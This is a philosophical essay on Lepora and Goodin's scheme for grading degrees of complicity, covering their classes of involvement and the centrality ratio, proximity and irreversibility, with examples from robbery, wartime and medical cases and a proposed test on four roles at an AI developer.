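# Degrees of complicity: Lepora and Goodin's scheme, and whether it can rank the people who build advanced AI

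## What complicity is and why it might come in degrees

Complicity is contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. In criminal law, the idea determines when a helper is liable for another person's crime. In ethics, it also covers cases that no court would hear, such as a charity whose food parcels end up feeding a militia. Lawyers mostly ask whether or not someone is an accomplice. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Lepora and Goodin argue that complicity comes in degrees, and they propose a way to measure it. Chiara Lepora is a doctor who has worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and Robert Goodin is a philosopher at the Australian National University.

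The book's first chapter begins with a question a young soldier asked Lepora. She had just finished a medical information session in a very poor country, during a long conflict in which fighters used rape as a military strategy. He asked whether he should use condoms when committing rape, and she said yes. She had no doubt that he had a duty not to rape anyone, but she also thought a condom might spare a victim an infection or a pregnancy on top of the assault. Her answer raises the question of whether she became complicit in what he might go on to do. She could have refused to answer, or lied about how well condoms work in the hope that fear of disease would deter him, but it was not obvious that either would have been better for her, for him or for anyone he later attacked.

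Her worry contains several questions. Did she contribute to the wrong at all? If she did, is she responsible for that, and how bad was it? Might answering him still have been the right thing to do?

### What counts as a contribution

The principal wrong is the wrongful act or practice to which others contribute. Here it is rape, committed by the soldier. A contributor's act causally helps the principal wrong, or could help it, without being part of it. A co-principal's act is part of the wrong itself, as when two men together beat up a third. In *On complicity and compromise* (2017), a short summary of their book, Lepora and Goodin do not count co-principals as complicit, because co-principals have done something worse and each bears full responsibility for the outcome. An act that could have no causal effect on the wrong is not complicity either, however distasteful. Pardoning a crime that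 is wholly in the past can be an example.

The doctor is plainly not a co-principal. Whether she is a contributor depends on what her answer could have done. If the soldier was going to commit rape whatever she told him, her "yes" affected how much harm the victim suffered but did not help bring about the rape. If fear of disease was part of what restrained him, she removed a reason for restraint. The definition requires only a potential contribution, so she is a contributor if her answer could realistically have helped bring about the rape, even if he would probably have gone ahead anyway.

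The same dispute arises in drug policy, where critics accuse needle exchanges of complicity in drug use. *An ethical defense of safer supply* reports a reply by Timothy Kirschenheiter and John Corvino. They rely on the philosopher Gregory Mellema's analysis, in which one way to be complicit is to facilitate a harm, meaning to make it more likely. They conclude that needle exchanges and supervised injection sites do not involve complicity even if drug use is immoral, at least if wrongdoing is a matter of the harm that results. That condition limits how far their argument helps the doctor, because rape wrongs the victim however little disease it spreads. An answer that reduced the harm but also made the rape more likely would still have contributed to a wrong.

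A causal link does not settle responsibility. Lepora and Goodin set three minimum conditions for having what they call a case to answer:

- The person contributes neither involuntarily nor by accident.
- The person knows that the act contributes, or is culpably ignorant of it.
- The person knows that the other's act is wrong, or is culpably ignorant of that.

A person's ignorance is culpable only if someone in their position could have found out the truth and they should have taken the trouble to do so.

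Complicity does not require joining in the wrong or wanting it to succeed. A householder who gives money to a Boy Scout at the door contributes to the troop's project without joining the troop. Suppose the money goes instead to someone who will use it to buy weapons and kill people. A donor who knows this can be called to account, even if he privately hopes that the killing never happens. Some philosophers and lawyers require more, namely an intention to take part or to see the wrong succeed. Whether intention is required matters a great deal for people who work inside large organisations, since most of them can truthfully say that they never wanted any harm.

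### Wrong acts, blameworthy people and justified choices

It is easy to slide from "she helped with something terrible" to "she is a terrible person" or "she should have refused". Neither follows.

In a case that Lepora and Goodin use, Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a woman, and Jim shoots her. What Jim did is worse than what Sam did, because Jim killed someone and Sam made a threat. Yet Sam is more to blame, since he acted freely and Jim acted under duress. How bad an act is therefore differs from how much blame the person who did it deserves. Lepora and Goodin conclude that a helper's blame depends on how bad the wrong is, not on how much blame the wrongdoer deserves. So an excuse that belongs to the wrongdoer, such as duress, does not reduce the helper's blame.

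Helpers can have excuses of their own. Joseph Reagle, in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives the example of a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint. She contributes to the robbery and knows it, but she bears no blame because she has no real choice.

Justification is different from excuse. Oskar Schindler was not under duress when he befriended Nazi officers and ran factories whose products supplied the German war effort. In *The Tortured Patient*, an article on doctors who treat victims of torture, Lepora and Millum (2011) count him as complicit in the regime. They also think he did the right thing, because his standing with the Nazis let him keep more than 1,200 Jewish workers from deportation and death. The teller needs an excuse for what she did, but Schindler was justified once he was using his position to save people, because the good he did outweighed the wrong he contributed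 to.

### Pro tanto blame

An act can be right overall and still have something count against it, as in Schindler's case. Philosophers use the Latin term *pro tanto*, "to that extent", for this. Pro tanto blame is the blame an act earns before we weigh any good it does against it.

Suppose a father knows his daughter and her friends are going to a party where they will drink under age. He drives them there and back so that none of them drives. He knows that taking them there makes the drinking a little easier. He deserves some pro tanto blame for that, though not much, since the wrong is small and they could have found another way to get there. But he also keeps them from driving home drunk, which is a serious good, and most people would say that on balance he did well.

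Pro tanto blame is only one part of the overall judgment of an act. Someone can accept it and still hold that no blame is left once the good has been counted, so applying it to a person who did the right thing is less strange than it sounds. Recognizing this blame also has a practical use. Lepora and Millum say that people should keep complicity to a minimum even where it is justified. If the father could keep the teenagers off the road just as well by collecting them at midnight and leaving them to make their own way there, he has a reason to do only that. He would miss that reason if he told himself that his good intentions had freed him from any blame from the start.

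The doctor's answer to the soldier fits this pattern. If it contributed to rape at all, she deserves pro tanto blame for it, but any infections and pregnancies it prevented must be weighed against that blame. The overall judgment depends partly on whether fear of disease would have stopped the soldier, which she could not know.

### Why a yes-or-no verdict is too coarse

A man drives a bank robber to the bank, waits outside with the engine running and drives him away. An hour earlier, a petrol station attendant sold the driver a full tank. If the attendant didn't know what the petrol was for and had no reason to ask, he is not to blame for the robbery. Courts are similarly reluctant to hold shopkeepers liable. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, quotes a US Supreme Court ruling, from a civil case, that an ordinary merchant is not liable for every criminal misuse of his goods, even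 if he knows that some buyers will misuse them.

But suppose the attendant overheard the plan and sold the petrol anyway. Now he and the driver have both knowingly helped a robbery, and an all-or-nothing verdict puts them in the same class. Nearly everyone will think this misses a difference between them.

Lepora and Goodin's scheme separates the getaway driver from the petrol station attendant before measuring degrees of complicity. On Reagle's reading, a driver who belongs to the gang is a co-principal, because driving is his share of the robbery, while the attendant is only a contributor. Contributors also vary a good deal. Stewart (2014), in *Complicity*, a survey of how different legal systems treat helpers, imagines a bank clerk who gives the robber the code to the vault in return for a cut of the money and is nowhere near the bank on the day. Like the attendant, the clerk helps from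 outside. But the code spares the robber the trouble of blowing the safe open, whereas he could probably have bought petrol elsewhere, and only the clerk is helping for a share of the proceeds. Calling them both "complicit" doesn't capture these differences.

Even two people doing the same job can be complicit to different degrees. Lepora and Millum describe two psychologists who each examine a prisoner and write up the results, knowing that torturers will read the file. One records an extreme fear of spiders, and the other records only an anxiety disorder. Both reports are accurate, but the torturers can use the first by shutting the prisoner in a box with insects. Both psychologists seem complicit, but the first seems more so.

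In many legal systems, a guilty verdict doesn't reflect degrees of complicity, and a person who knowingly aids a crime is guilty of that crime, however small the help. Kaiserman (2021) gives examples from the case law in *Against Accomplice Liability*. One defendant was found guilty of theft for holding the thief's baby while he emptied a cash register, and another was found guilty of making bootleg liquor for bringing the bootlegger his lunch. Kaiserman also cites a report on public attitudes in England, where nearly 80% of people thought murder charges inappropriate for those who help or encourage others to kill. The two cases are better evidence for degrees than the survey, because the verdicts seem wrong given how little the helpers did. The survey suggests that people distinguish helpers from killers, which a scheme with only two categories could also do.

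One reply is that the verdict can stay binary as long as the punishment varies. Stewart describes theorists who would go further and abolish the category of accomplice, treating everyone who culpably causes a crime as a perpetrator and leaving judges to weigh each person's part at sentencing. England and France give helpers the same sentencing range as the main offender, while Germany caps the penalty for those who aid a crime at three quarters of the maximum. Kaiserman answers that sentencing can't always reflect how much each person contributed, because in England a murder conviction carries a life sentence even for someone whose help was trivial. Kaiserman also argues that people care about what they are convicted of as well as how long they serve.

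The reply is even weaker outside the courts. In a trial, the judge can take the differences into account at a later stage. An accusation of complicity in a newspaper or at the dinner table usually has no later stage, so the differences that the word leaves out tend to go unmentioned.

None of this proves that complicity is a single quantity. In *Complicity*, Bazargan-Forward (2017) argues that the standard cases in criminal law need no special notion of complicity, because ordinary accounts of liability for causing harm can cover them. If he is right, many degrees of complicity are degrees of causal contribution. Lepora and Millum would call this incomplete, because they hold that complicity has two dimensions, the help a person gives and the extent to which that person shares the wrongdoer's intentions. A person can score high on one and low on the other, so the two dimensions do not automatically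 yield one ranking. This becomes a problem when the people being ranked do very different jobs.

### Four people at an AI developer

Companies that build advanced AI models employ and depend on people who do very different jobs. Four of them make a useful test of whether the scheme can rank anyone outside the robberies and war zones for which philosophers and lawyers usually reach for it:

- **The pretraining researcher** is one of several hundred, and makes training more efficient. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text and other data.
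- **The safety tester** checks new models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. The developer requires the tester's results before a release.
- **The infrastructure engineer** builds and runs the computing clusters, the linked banks of specialised chips on which the models are trained and used.
- **The investor** put money into a private funding round and has no board seat.

Our intuitions about each of them conflict. The researcher's work goes straight into the model, but hundreds of colleagues do similar work. The tester is there to catch dangers, but the model can't be released until the tester's results are in. The engineer may never touch a model's design, though no model could exist without the machines. The investor is the furthest from the laboratory, yet the investor's money pays for everyone in it.

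Grading the four requires assuming, for the sake of argument, that the developer is wrongly imposing a risk of catastrophe on the rest of the world. Many people deny this, some because they think the risk is small and others because they think a careful developer makes the world safer than it would otherwise be.

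## Lepora and Goodin's classes of involvement

Lepora and Goodin sort people by their relation to the principal wrong before measuring how complicit anyone is. The third chapter of *On Complicity and Compromise* divides them into co-principals, contributors, and non-contributors. Non-contributors have some connection with the wrongdoers, but it doesn't contribute to the wrong.

Two tests determine how a person is involved in a wrong. The constitutive test is whether the person's act is part of the wrong itself. A bank robbery consists in taking a bank's money by force or threats, so whoever points the gun at the staff is a co-principal. If the act is not part of the wrong, the causal test is whether it could help the wrong happen. Selling the gang a shotgun could help, but playing cards with them a week after the robbery could not, at least if they never rob anyone again.

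In applying the causal test, Lepora and Goodin judge an act by what the person doing it could reasonably have expected at the time, whatever happened in the end. Suppose a friend lends the gang a second car in case the first breaks down, and the first runs perfectly. The friend is still a contributor, because the spare car might have saved the robbery.

One robbery can supply an example of every term:

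| Class | Term | Meaning | In the robbery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-principals | Full joint wrongdoing | People share a plan and do the same thing | Two gunmen plan the raid, walk in together and both threaten the staff |
| | Co-operation | People share a plan and carry out different parts of it | The lookout watches the street while the gunmen are inside |
| | Conspiracy | People make the plan together | A former guard works out the plan with the gunmen, then drops out |
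| | Collusion | People take part by secret agreement | A cashier pretends to be frightened and fills the bags, having agreed to do so for a share |
| Contributors | Collaboration | Someone goes along with a plan that others made | A teller opens the vault at gunpoint |
| | Complicity simpliciter | Someone helps in a way that no other term covers | The petrol station attendant overhears the plan and fills the tank anyway |
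| Non-contributors | Connivance | Someone tacitly lets the wrong happen by overlooking it | A passer-by sees the raid, knows the police are already coming, and walks on |
| | Condoning | Someone forgives the wrong | The lookout's brother forgives him afterwards |
| | Consorting | Someone keeps company with the wrongdoers | An old friend still plays cards with the gunmen |
| | Contiguity | Someone is physically close to the wrongdoers | A tenant lives above the garage where the gang keeps its car |

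### Taking part and helping

The book's first chapter compares co-principals to business partners, each of whom is liable for all of the firm's debts. The lookout is likewise responsible for the whole crime, not just for standing in the street.

The cashier and the teller both give the gunmen access to the bank's money. The cashier has joined the plan, and handing over the money is her share of the robbery, whereas the teller is giving in to a plan that other people have forced on her. So the constitutive test depends on whether someone is acting together with the others, as well as on what they do.

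That makes some people hard to classify. The clerk who sells the robber the vault code for a cut of the money has a secret deal too. If he merely sold some information, he is a contributor. If supplying the code was the job the gang gave him, it is difficult to see why he belongs in a different class from the lookout.

Conspiracy fits slightly oddly in the first class, because someone can plan a robbery without carrying it out. Reagle therefore treats a planner who backs out as a co-principal in the conspiracy but only a contributor to the robbery. American law makes a similar distinction. CALI's *Group Criminality*, a chapter in a criminal law casebook, explains that conspiracy is a separate offence, whereas complicity is a way of holding someone liable for another person's crime.

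Contributors are also a mixed group. Collaborators may be willing or unwilling. Lepora and Goodin mention the French collaborators of the Vichy regime, most of whom followed Hitler's plan without fundamentally affecting its content, though some followed it enthusiastically. The blameless teller is in the same class, because class depends only on how someone was involved.

"Simpliciter" is Latin for "simply" or "without qualification", and complicity simpliciter is the class for everyone left over from the other classes. Lepora and Goodin put in it both a scientist who helps draw up the plan for building a nuclear bomb and one who does a technical job for pay, to someone else's specification. Since the same label covers both, a reader can learn very little from it about how complicit either one is. Judging their degree of complicity requires further measures, such as how central each contribution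 was.

### When looking away becomes complicity

A non-contributor can become a contributor without doing anything new. Suppose a neighbour sees the gang carrying the money into their flat and decides to ignore it. The robbery is over, so her silence can't have helped it. But the gang saw her looking, and after a few weeks they realise she hasn't told anyone. They now think the flat is a safe base, which is one of their reasons for going ahead with a second robbery.

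Her silence about the first robbery helped bring about the second. She connived at the first but is complicit only in the second. If she could have foreseen that the gang would rely on her, she needs to justify her silence.

The other three kinds of non-contributor can become contributors in the same way. *On Complicity and Compromise* points out that condoning a wrong can help to sustain a practice, and so contribute to later wrongs. The brother's forgiveness might reassure the lookout that his family will stand by him next time. The card-playing friend might make the gunmen look respectable. Even contiguity can contribute. If the police hold their fire because customers are standing near the gunmen, the customers' presence has helped the robbery, though nobody would blame them for it.

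Silence is harder to classify when the wrongdoers don't rely on it. Suppose the neighbour sees the gang leaving with masks and guns and could stop them with a phone call, but they have never thought about her. In a later chapter, Lepora and Goodin describe contributors as people who "did (or failed to do)" things causally related to the wrong, so her failure to call seems to count. But a great many people could prevent some wrong and don't, and it would be strange to call them all complicit. The case is clearer when the gang counts on her, because her silence is then part of why they go ahead.

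### Where accomplices fit

The book has no separate class of accomplices, although a common summary of the scheme lists co-principals, accomplices, contributors and connivers, in descending order. The first chapter uses the word "accomplice" to describe what criminal lawyers look for, but does not include it in the list of terms that the third chapter will define. An accomplice is roughly a contributor who deserves blame, so the summary lists the same people twice. It also gives connivers a separate rank at the bottom, although the neighbour who connived at the first robbery was a contributor to the second.

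"Accomplice" only roughly matches "blameworthy contributor" because the law distinguishes accomplices from principals differently. In *R v Jogee*, the UK Supreme Court gave the example of someone who keeps guard outside a bank during an armed robbery. It called him an accessory, the formal word for an accomplice, and said he is as guilty as the principal who goes in with a shotgun. On Reagle's reading of the book, the lookout is instead a co-principal.

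The lookout is responsible for the whole robbery both in court and in Lepora and Goodin's scheme, but for different reasons. The court finds him guilty under a rule that covers every accessory. Lepora and Goodin hold him fully responsible because he is one of the people committing the robbery, and that reason doesn't extend to people less directly involved, such as the petrol station attendant.

Lepora and Goodin seem to have changed their own classification. In an earlier article, *Grading complicity in Rwandan refugee camps* (2011), they grouped co-operation, collaboration and collusion together, apart from connivance and condoning. In the book, they no longer group collaboration with co-operation and collusion, because a collaborator's act is not part of the wrong. This suggests that the vocabulary is partly a matter of choice. *Complicity as Political Rhetoric* goes further and argues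 that people start to disagree about what complicity means as soon as they apply the word to examples.

That warning is fair for the labels, but it matters less for the tests. Two people can disagree about whether the cashier "colluded" or "co-operated" and still agree that she took part in the robbery.

### The bombers over Dresden

In February 1945, hundreds of Allied bombers attacked the German city of Dresden, and the fires merged into a firestorm that killed tens of thousands of people. With so many planes involved, the city would have burned even if one pilot had been ill that day, so it may seem that no single crew mattered.

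Lepora and Goodin reply partly by separating the outcome from the act. The crews' combined actions caused the firestorm, which was the outcome, and constituted the firebombing, which was the wrongful act. Each crew was only one small cause of the firestorm among hundreds, but each crew firebombed Dresden, even if the death toll would have been the same without it.

The crews are causes if the wrong is described as "the firestorm" and co-principals if it is described as "the firebombing", so perhaps rewording the wrong can move anyone from class to class. Such rewording has at least one limit. The wrong at Dresden was something people did, so a description of it has to name an act. A firestorm started by lightning would kill people without anyone having wronged them. That is a reason to prefer "the firebombing", and so to count the crews as co-principals.

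But it doesn't specify how much the act includes. The mechanics who loaded the bombs did not bomb Dresden, so they look like contributors. But if the wrong was the whole campaign of bombing German cities, keeping the planes armed was arguably part of it, which would make the mechanics co-principals. If the wrong was only the release of the bombs, even the pilot becomes a contributor to what the bomb aimer did.

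In *Complicity: Ethics and Law for a Collective Age*, Christopher Kutz (2000) imagines a prosecutor saying that "they" committed bank robbery. He asks whether "they" includes a dealer who sold one of the group a shotgun without checking the buyer's police record. He also asks whether "they" conspired to rob a bank if the driver knew about the robbery but not that the target was a bank.

These choices matter because a contributor's responsibility comes in degrees, while a co-principal is responsible for the whole wrong. The mechanic did the same work with the same knowledge under either description, and it is hard to believe that rewording the wrong could make him so much more responsible. The best safeguard is to describe the wrong before classifying anyone, justify the breadth of that description, and use it for everyone. At an AI developer, the description may determine whether the pretraining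 researcher is a contributor or a co-principal.

### Mellema's division

Mellema (2016), in *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, distinguishes enabling, facilitating and condoning a harm. Someone enables a harm by supplying a key ingredient of it, facilitates it by making it more likely, and condones it by endorsing it, openly or tacitly. The dealer who sells the gang a shotgun enables the robbery. A customer who tells them when the vault is fullest facilitates it, and a friend who urges them on condones it.

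Mellema sorts people by the kind of help they give. He separates the dealer from the customer, whereas Lepora and Goodin put both in their catch-all class of the simply complicit. The two schemes also use "condoning" differently. Mellema counts urging someone to commit a crime as condoning it, while Lepora and Goodin use the word for forgiveness.

It is not always clear what counts as a key ingredient. Kirschenheiter and Corvino, who defend needle exchanges, compare clean needles to a baseball cap that someone gives a murderer, which is incidental to the murder. In *An ethical defense of safer supply*, Arthur Krieger replies that the answer depends on how the harm actually comes about. If someone overdoses using a needle from the exchange, the exchange supplied a key ingredient, even if the person could have found a needle elsewhere. By that standard, the petrol in the getaway car is also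 a key ingredient, and the attendant enables the robbery just as the arms dealer does. That may be right, but it means that "enabling" covers very unequal amounts of help.

Mellema also thinks that someone who covers for a wrongdoer afterwards can be complicit in the original wrong. A review of *Complicity and Moral Accountability* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that it is too late to contribute to something already done. Someone who hides robbers after a robbery is helping with a second wrong, escaping justice. Lepora and Goodin's causal test gives the same answer, which seems right.

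The larger disagreement is about blame. For Mellema, contributing to a wrong in a way that makes someone an accomplice is always blameworthy, so blameless complicity is a contradiction in terms. Lepora and Goodin, by contrast, can call the teller at gunpoint complicit but blameless. They can also say that an undercover police officer who drives for the gang has helped with the robbery, and then ask whether the evidence he gathered justified his help. A criticism in the review is that Mellema says little about cases like the undercover officer's because he rules out blameless complicity from the start.

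## Centrality, proximity and irreversibility

The petrol station attendant and the clerk who sells the vault code are both contributors, so we can't tell from their class which of them contributed more. Lepora and Goodin judge how much each person contributed using the measures in the fourth chapter of *On Complicity and Compromise*. The causal measures compare what could happen with a person's help to what could happen without it.

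### Essential and inessential acts

An act is definitely essential to a wrong if the wrong could not happen without it. Such an act is either part of the wrong, as a co-principal's act is, or a necessary cause in every way the wrong might realistically come about. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives the example of someone who smuggles a sniper rifle past security to an assassin. If the assassin has no other way to get a weapon, the smuggler's act is definitely essential to the murder.

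An act is potentially essential if it is necessary in some of the ways a wrong could happen, but not in all of them. Suppose a back-up assassin waits in case the first assassin's gun jams. If it jams, the murder depends on the back-up. Lepora and Goodin call her role potentially essential even if the first shot is fatal.

Lepora and Goodin treat a firing squad in the same way. Four marksmen fire, and all four bullets strike the victim's heart at the same moment. No marksman made a difference, because the other three bullets would have killed the victim anyway, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody contributed to the death. Each shot was potentially essential, since the other three guns might have jammed. The marksmen are arguably co-principals, like the bomber crews over Dresden, but contributors who aren't principals can be in the same position, as when four friends each lend a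 gang a car and one would have been enough.

Finally, an act is necessarily inessential if no route to the wrong depends on it. If a robber's cousin sits at home silently hoping that the raid succeeds, his hoping is necessarily inessential, so he is not a contributor.

The boundary between the last two categories is not sharp. Lepora and Goodin consider only "suitably nearby" possible worlds, roughly those close enough to the actual one to take seriously. Three guns jamming at once is unlikely, but it could happen. If an act would matter only after a dozen such coincidences, it is hard to say whether it is potentially essential.

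### The centrality ratio

"Potentially essential" covers both a back-up assassin whose partner has a very unreliable gun and one whose partner almost never misses. To separate them, Lepora and Goodin introduce centrality. Suppose a wrong could happen in N ways, and an act is necessary on M of them. Weight each way by its probability. Then:

centrality = pM / pN

Here pN is the combined probability of all the ways the wrong could happen, and pM is the combined probability of those in which the act is necessary. Centrality is 1 for a definitely essential act and 0 for a necessarily inessential one.

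For example, a locksmith cuts a gang a copy of the key to a bank's staff door, knowing what they want it for. The gang hasn't settled on a plan. Assuming that they do rob the bank, there are four ways they might do it:

| How the gang robs the bank | Probability | Is the locksmith's key necessary? | Is it necessary if another locksmith is willing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the staff door on a weeknight | 0.4 | Yes | No |
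| Through the front door in opening hours | 0.3 | No | No |
| Through the wall of the shop next door | 0.2 | No | No |
| Through the staff door on a bank holiday, at short notice | 0.1 | Yes | Yes |

The key is necessary for both staff-door plans, so the locksmith's centrality is (0.4 + 0.1) / (0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.5.

The last column adds a second locksmith across town, who would have cut the same key but closes on bank holidays. The gang could have gone to him before a weeknight raid, so the first locksmith's help is no longer necessary for that plan. It is still necessary for the bank holiday plan, and the first locksmith's centrality falls to 0.1.

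### Replaceable helpers

The first locksmith did the same thing in both versions, but his score fell by four fifths because somebody else was willing to do it. Under the scheme, a person who could easily be replaced is therefore less central than someone with a rare skill, even if they do identical work.

But if the second locksmith had cut the key while the first stood ready to do it, the second would also have had a low score. Whichever of them cuts the key is nearly inessential, yet if both refused, the gang would lose plans that account for half the probability. The firing squad is a more extreme case. If each of the four guns has a one-in-ten chance of jamming, independently of the others, a marksman's shot is necessary only when his own gun works and the other three jam. His centrality is about 0.0009. The four scores add up to less than 0.004, although the victim was almost certain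 to die.

A replaceable helper can therefore say that if he hadn't helped, someone else would have. *Complicity and Causality* (Gardner 2007) discusses arms dealers who say this and argues that it is usually a bad defence. Gardner, a legal philosopher, holds that all complicity is causal. On his view, principals and accomplices both make a difference to the world, but accomplices make theirs through what principals do. Someone who lends a burglar tools is complicit if the tools helped, even if the burglar would have got in without them.

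The arms dealer says that his rivals would have filled the order, so there would have been just as many arms deals without him. Gardner replies that the dealer still has to answer for the deals he added. The dealer can offer the rivals' deals he prevented as a justification only if he traded in order to prevent them. He could do so if he took an order to stop a rival from supplying something deadlier, but not if he just wanted the money.

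For Lepora and Goodin, a willing substitute makes the contribution itself smaller, whereas for Gardner the substitute matters only to whether the contributor can justify it. Both have a point. If the locksmith is wondering how much good it would do to refuse, the other locksmith is highly relevant. But if the gang has used his key, it is strange for him to say that he hardly contributed because they could have bought one elsewhere. The centrality ratio suits the first situation better, and it is less obvious that it should decide how much blame he deserves in the second.

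The problem gets worse as the number of contributors grows. In *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, Katz (2023) imagines Carla, who buys a dress from a large chain although she knows that child slaves made it. The chain would reconsider the product only if annual sales fell below ten thousand, but other customers buy a million of the dresses. Katz argues that Carla's purchase is potentially essential, because enough other shoppers might have decided, without her knowing, not to buy. On this view she is complicit, but only to a minute degree.

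Centrality depends on how close the situation is to a tipping point as well as on how many people contribute, so it would be a mistake to work out its degree by dividing one by the number of customers. Katz borrows an example from Mark Budolfson, in which a manufacturer makes 20,000 shirts a month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. He would increase production only if sales reached 18,000, so the chance that one more sale makes him do so is much smaller than one in 18,000.

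Katz accepts that such a small contribution may not explain why Carla shouldn't buy the dress. He suggests other reasons, such as her own integrity and the disregard for the slaves that a knowing purchase expresses. But he thinks this disregard is closer to an offence against them than to a clear moral wrong. A defender of Lepora and Goodin could accept these reasons without changing the causal score.

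### Proximity

Proximity depends on how few further events and choices lie between a contribution and the wrong, not on physical distance. A hacker on another continent who turns off the alarm as the gunmen reach the bank is close to the robbery. A shopkeeper next door who sold one of them gloves the previous winter is far from it.

Lepora and Goodin call the remaining steps "chance and choice nodes". After the locksmith cuts the key, the gang might quarrel, the car might break down, or the lookout might lose his nerve. More of these nodes make it less certain that the contribution will lead to the wrong, which Lepora and Goodin think reduces the contributor's responsibility. If each step has an independent 80% chance of success, a plan with one step left has an 80% chance of succeeding, while a plan with five left has only about a one-in-three chance.

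Gardner argues that there is no causal difference between another person's choice and an accident, even though a person can be held responsible and a broken-down car cannot. When someone hires a hitman, the hitman may change his mind, just as the wind may change after someone throws a ball. The hitman is fully responsible for the killing, but the killing is still a consequence of hiring him.

### Irreversibility and timing

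An early act can strongly influence a wrong if it locks in the steps that follow. Lepora and Goodin call this irreversibility, and they use it to argue that distant contributions are not always weak.

Suppose that a year before the robbery, a friend introduces the gang to a crime boss. The friend knows that the boss will pay the gang in advance to rob the bank and that he kills people who let him down. The gang still has to choose a date, find a car and get past the guards, so the introduction scores low on proximity. But once they have accepted the money, backing out is more dangerous than going ahead, so the introduction scores high on irreversibility.

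A contribution can also be very close to the wrongdoing but reversible. A man who lends the gang his car on the morning of the robbery can ask for the keys back until they leave.

Timing also matters, because help that comes after one robbery can contribute only to later ones, as the neighbour's silence did. In their short summary of the book, *On complicity and compromise*, Lepora and Goodin also mention frequency. Other things being equal, a dealer who buys the gang's stolen goods every month contributes more to their robberies than one who buys once.

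### Why foresight counts

The locksmith's centrality is 0.5 whether the gang uses his key or leaves it in a drawer and goes through the front door. Lepora and Goodin apply the same standard of foresight here as in the causal test, because they think morality is supposed to guide action. The locksmith has to decide whether to cut the key before anyone knows which plan the gang will choose, so a standard that depended on their choice could not help him. It would also be odd to give him one standard beforehand and judge him by another afterwards.

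A substitute lowers the locksmith's centrality only if he could have expected the gang to find one. If he reasonably believed that nobody else in town would cut the key, his centrality is 0.5, even if the man across town would have cut it. Culpable ignorance of what the key is for doesn't lower his score.

Gardner disagrees about help that has no effect. Like English law, he holds that assistance must actually assist, so if the key had no effect on the robbery, the locksmith only attempted to be complicit. Gardner allows that such an attempt may still be wrong. In ordinary speech, he seems right that an unused key contributed nothing. But his approach gives different labels to two locksmiths who did the same thing with the same knowledge, just because one gang changed its plan. If the purpose is to grade how people acted, there is good reason to ignore whether the key was used.

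### Dividing up the ways

Calculating centrality requires a list of the ways the wrong could happen, and different people could divide these up differently. For example, someone could split the front-door robbery into a version with masks and a version without. If centrality were the number of ways that require the key divided by the total number of ways, this split would reduce it from two in four to two in five. Weighting each way by its probability avoids the problem, because the two front-door versions share the original probability of 0.3 and the locksmith's centrality stays at 0.5.

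A different sort of redescription does change the score. If the list includes "through the staff door on a weeknight, with a key cut by the first locksmith", his help is necessary for that item by definition. The second locksmith then no longer makes a difference, and the score goes back up from 0.1 to 0.5.

The best reply is to describe each way without mentioning the act being graded, then ask whether the gang would have succeeded without it. This rules out the trick but still requires judgment. Without a key, the gang might have picked the lock, and two careful people could disagree about how likely that was. The ratio is therefore better for identifying large differences in centrality than for defending the difference between 0.4 and 0.5.

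### Counting the same uncertainty twice

The proximity measure reduces a contributor's responsibility because the wrong might not happen. Centrality is also calculated from probabilities, and saying that an act locks in later steps largely means that it makes them more probable. Someone who scores centrality, proximity and irreversibility separately may therefore count the same uncertainty more than once. In the chapter of *On Complicity and Compromise* on the Rwandan refugee camps, Lepora and Goodin warn that the measures "may well interact".

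Blomberg's *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action* describes two cases that help to test whether proximity matters apart from probability. In both, Stringer wants Mouzone dead. In the first, Stringer shoots Mouzone, knowing that the shot has a 0.8 chance of killing him. In the second, Stringer truthfully tells Omar that Mouzone murdered Omar's beloved, knowing that there is a 0.8 chance that Omar will decide to kill Mouzone and succeed. Omar freely kills him.

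Blomberg argues that Stringer is as much to blame for the killing in the second case as in the first. English and American criminal law supports the opposite view, because it treats Omar's free choice as breaking the link between Stringer's words and the death. If Blomberg is right, an intervening choice doesn't itself reduce blame, though it will often make the wrong less likely. His argument concerns people who intend the wrong, and most contributors don't. But Lepora and Goodin justify counting proximity by appealing to uncertainty, so they too have little reason to reduce blame for an extra step that doesn't change the probability of the wrong.

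They can still answer part of the objection. The probabilities in the locksmith example add up to 1 because they are conditional on the robbery taking place. If there is only a one-in-ten chance of any robbery, the four probabilities become 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. The locksmith's centrality is then 0.05 / 0.1, which is still 0.5. Centrality measures how far the wrong, if it happens, depends on his help, but not how likely the wrong is to happen, so proximity and irreversibility can add something.

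That answer works less well for the overlap between proximity and irreversibility. A plan with ten steps left, each 98% certain, is about as likely to succeed as a plan with one step left that is 80% certain. The first plan is further from completion but harder to reverse, and these differences roughly cancel out. It makes sense to treat proximity and irreversibility together as evidence of how likely the contribution made the wrong, rather than score them separately.

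### Whether causation has degrees

Grading contributions seems to assume that one person can be more of a cause than another. Philosophers disagree about whether that is possible and how to measure it. Sara Bernstein compares two murders. In each, two assassins shoot the victim. The first victim would have died from either shot alone. The second is unusually hardy, and it takes both shots to kill him.

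Bernstein points out that the comparison depends on what causation is. If causing something means supplying the force that produces it, each assassin contributes more to the death of the ordinary victim, because each supplied enough to kill him. If causing something means that it wouldn't have happened otherwise, each contributes more to the death of the hardy victim, because he would have survived if either assassin hadn't acted.

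Carolina Sartorio's examples suggest the opposite conclusion from some of Bernstein's. If an explosion requires three people to each press a button, Sartorio thinks each contributes less than someone who sets it off alone. If any one of the buttons would have been enough, she thinks each person contributes as much as someone acting alone. Bernstein imagines a hundred assassins who each press a button that would have killed the victim on its own, and expects us to find each of them less responsible because there are so many. Sartorio has also questioned whether causation comes in degrees at all.

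Centrality fits the idea that a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. Both assassins are definitely essential to the hardy victim's death, so each has a centrality of 1. If each gun has a one-in-ten chance of failing, each assassin's centrality in the ordinary victim's death is about 0.09.

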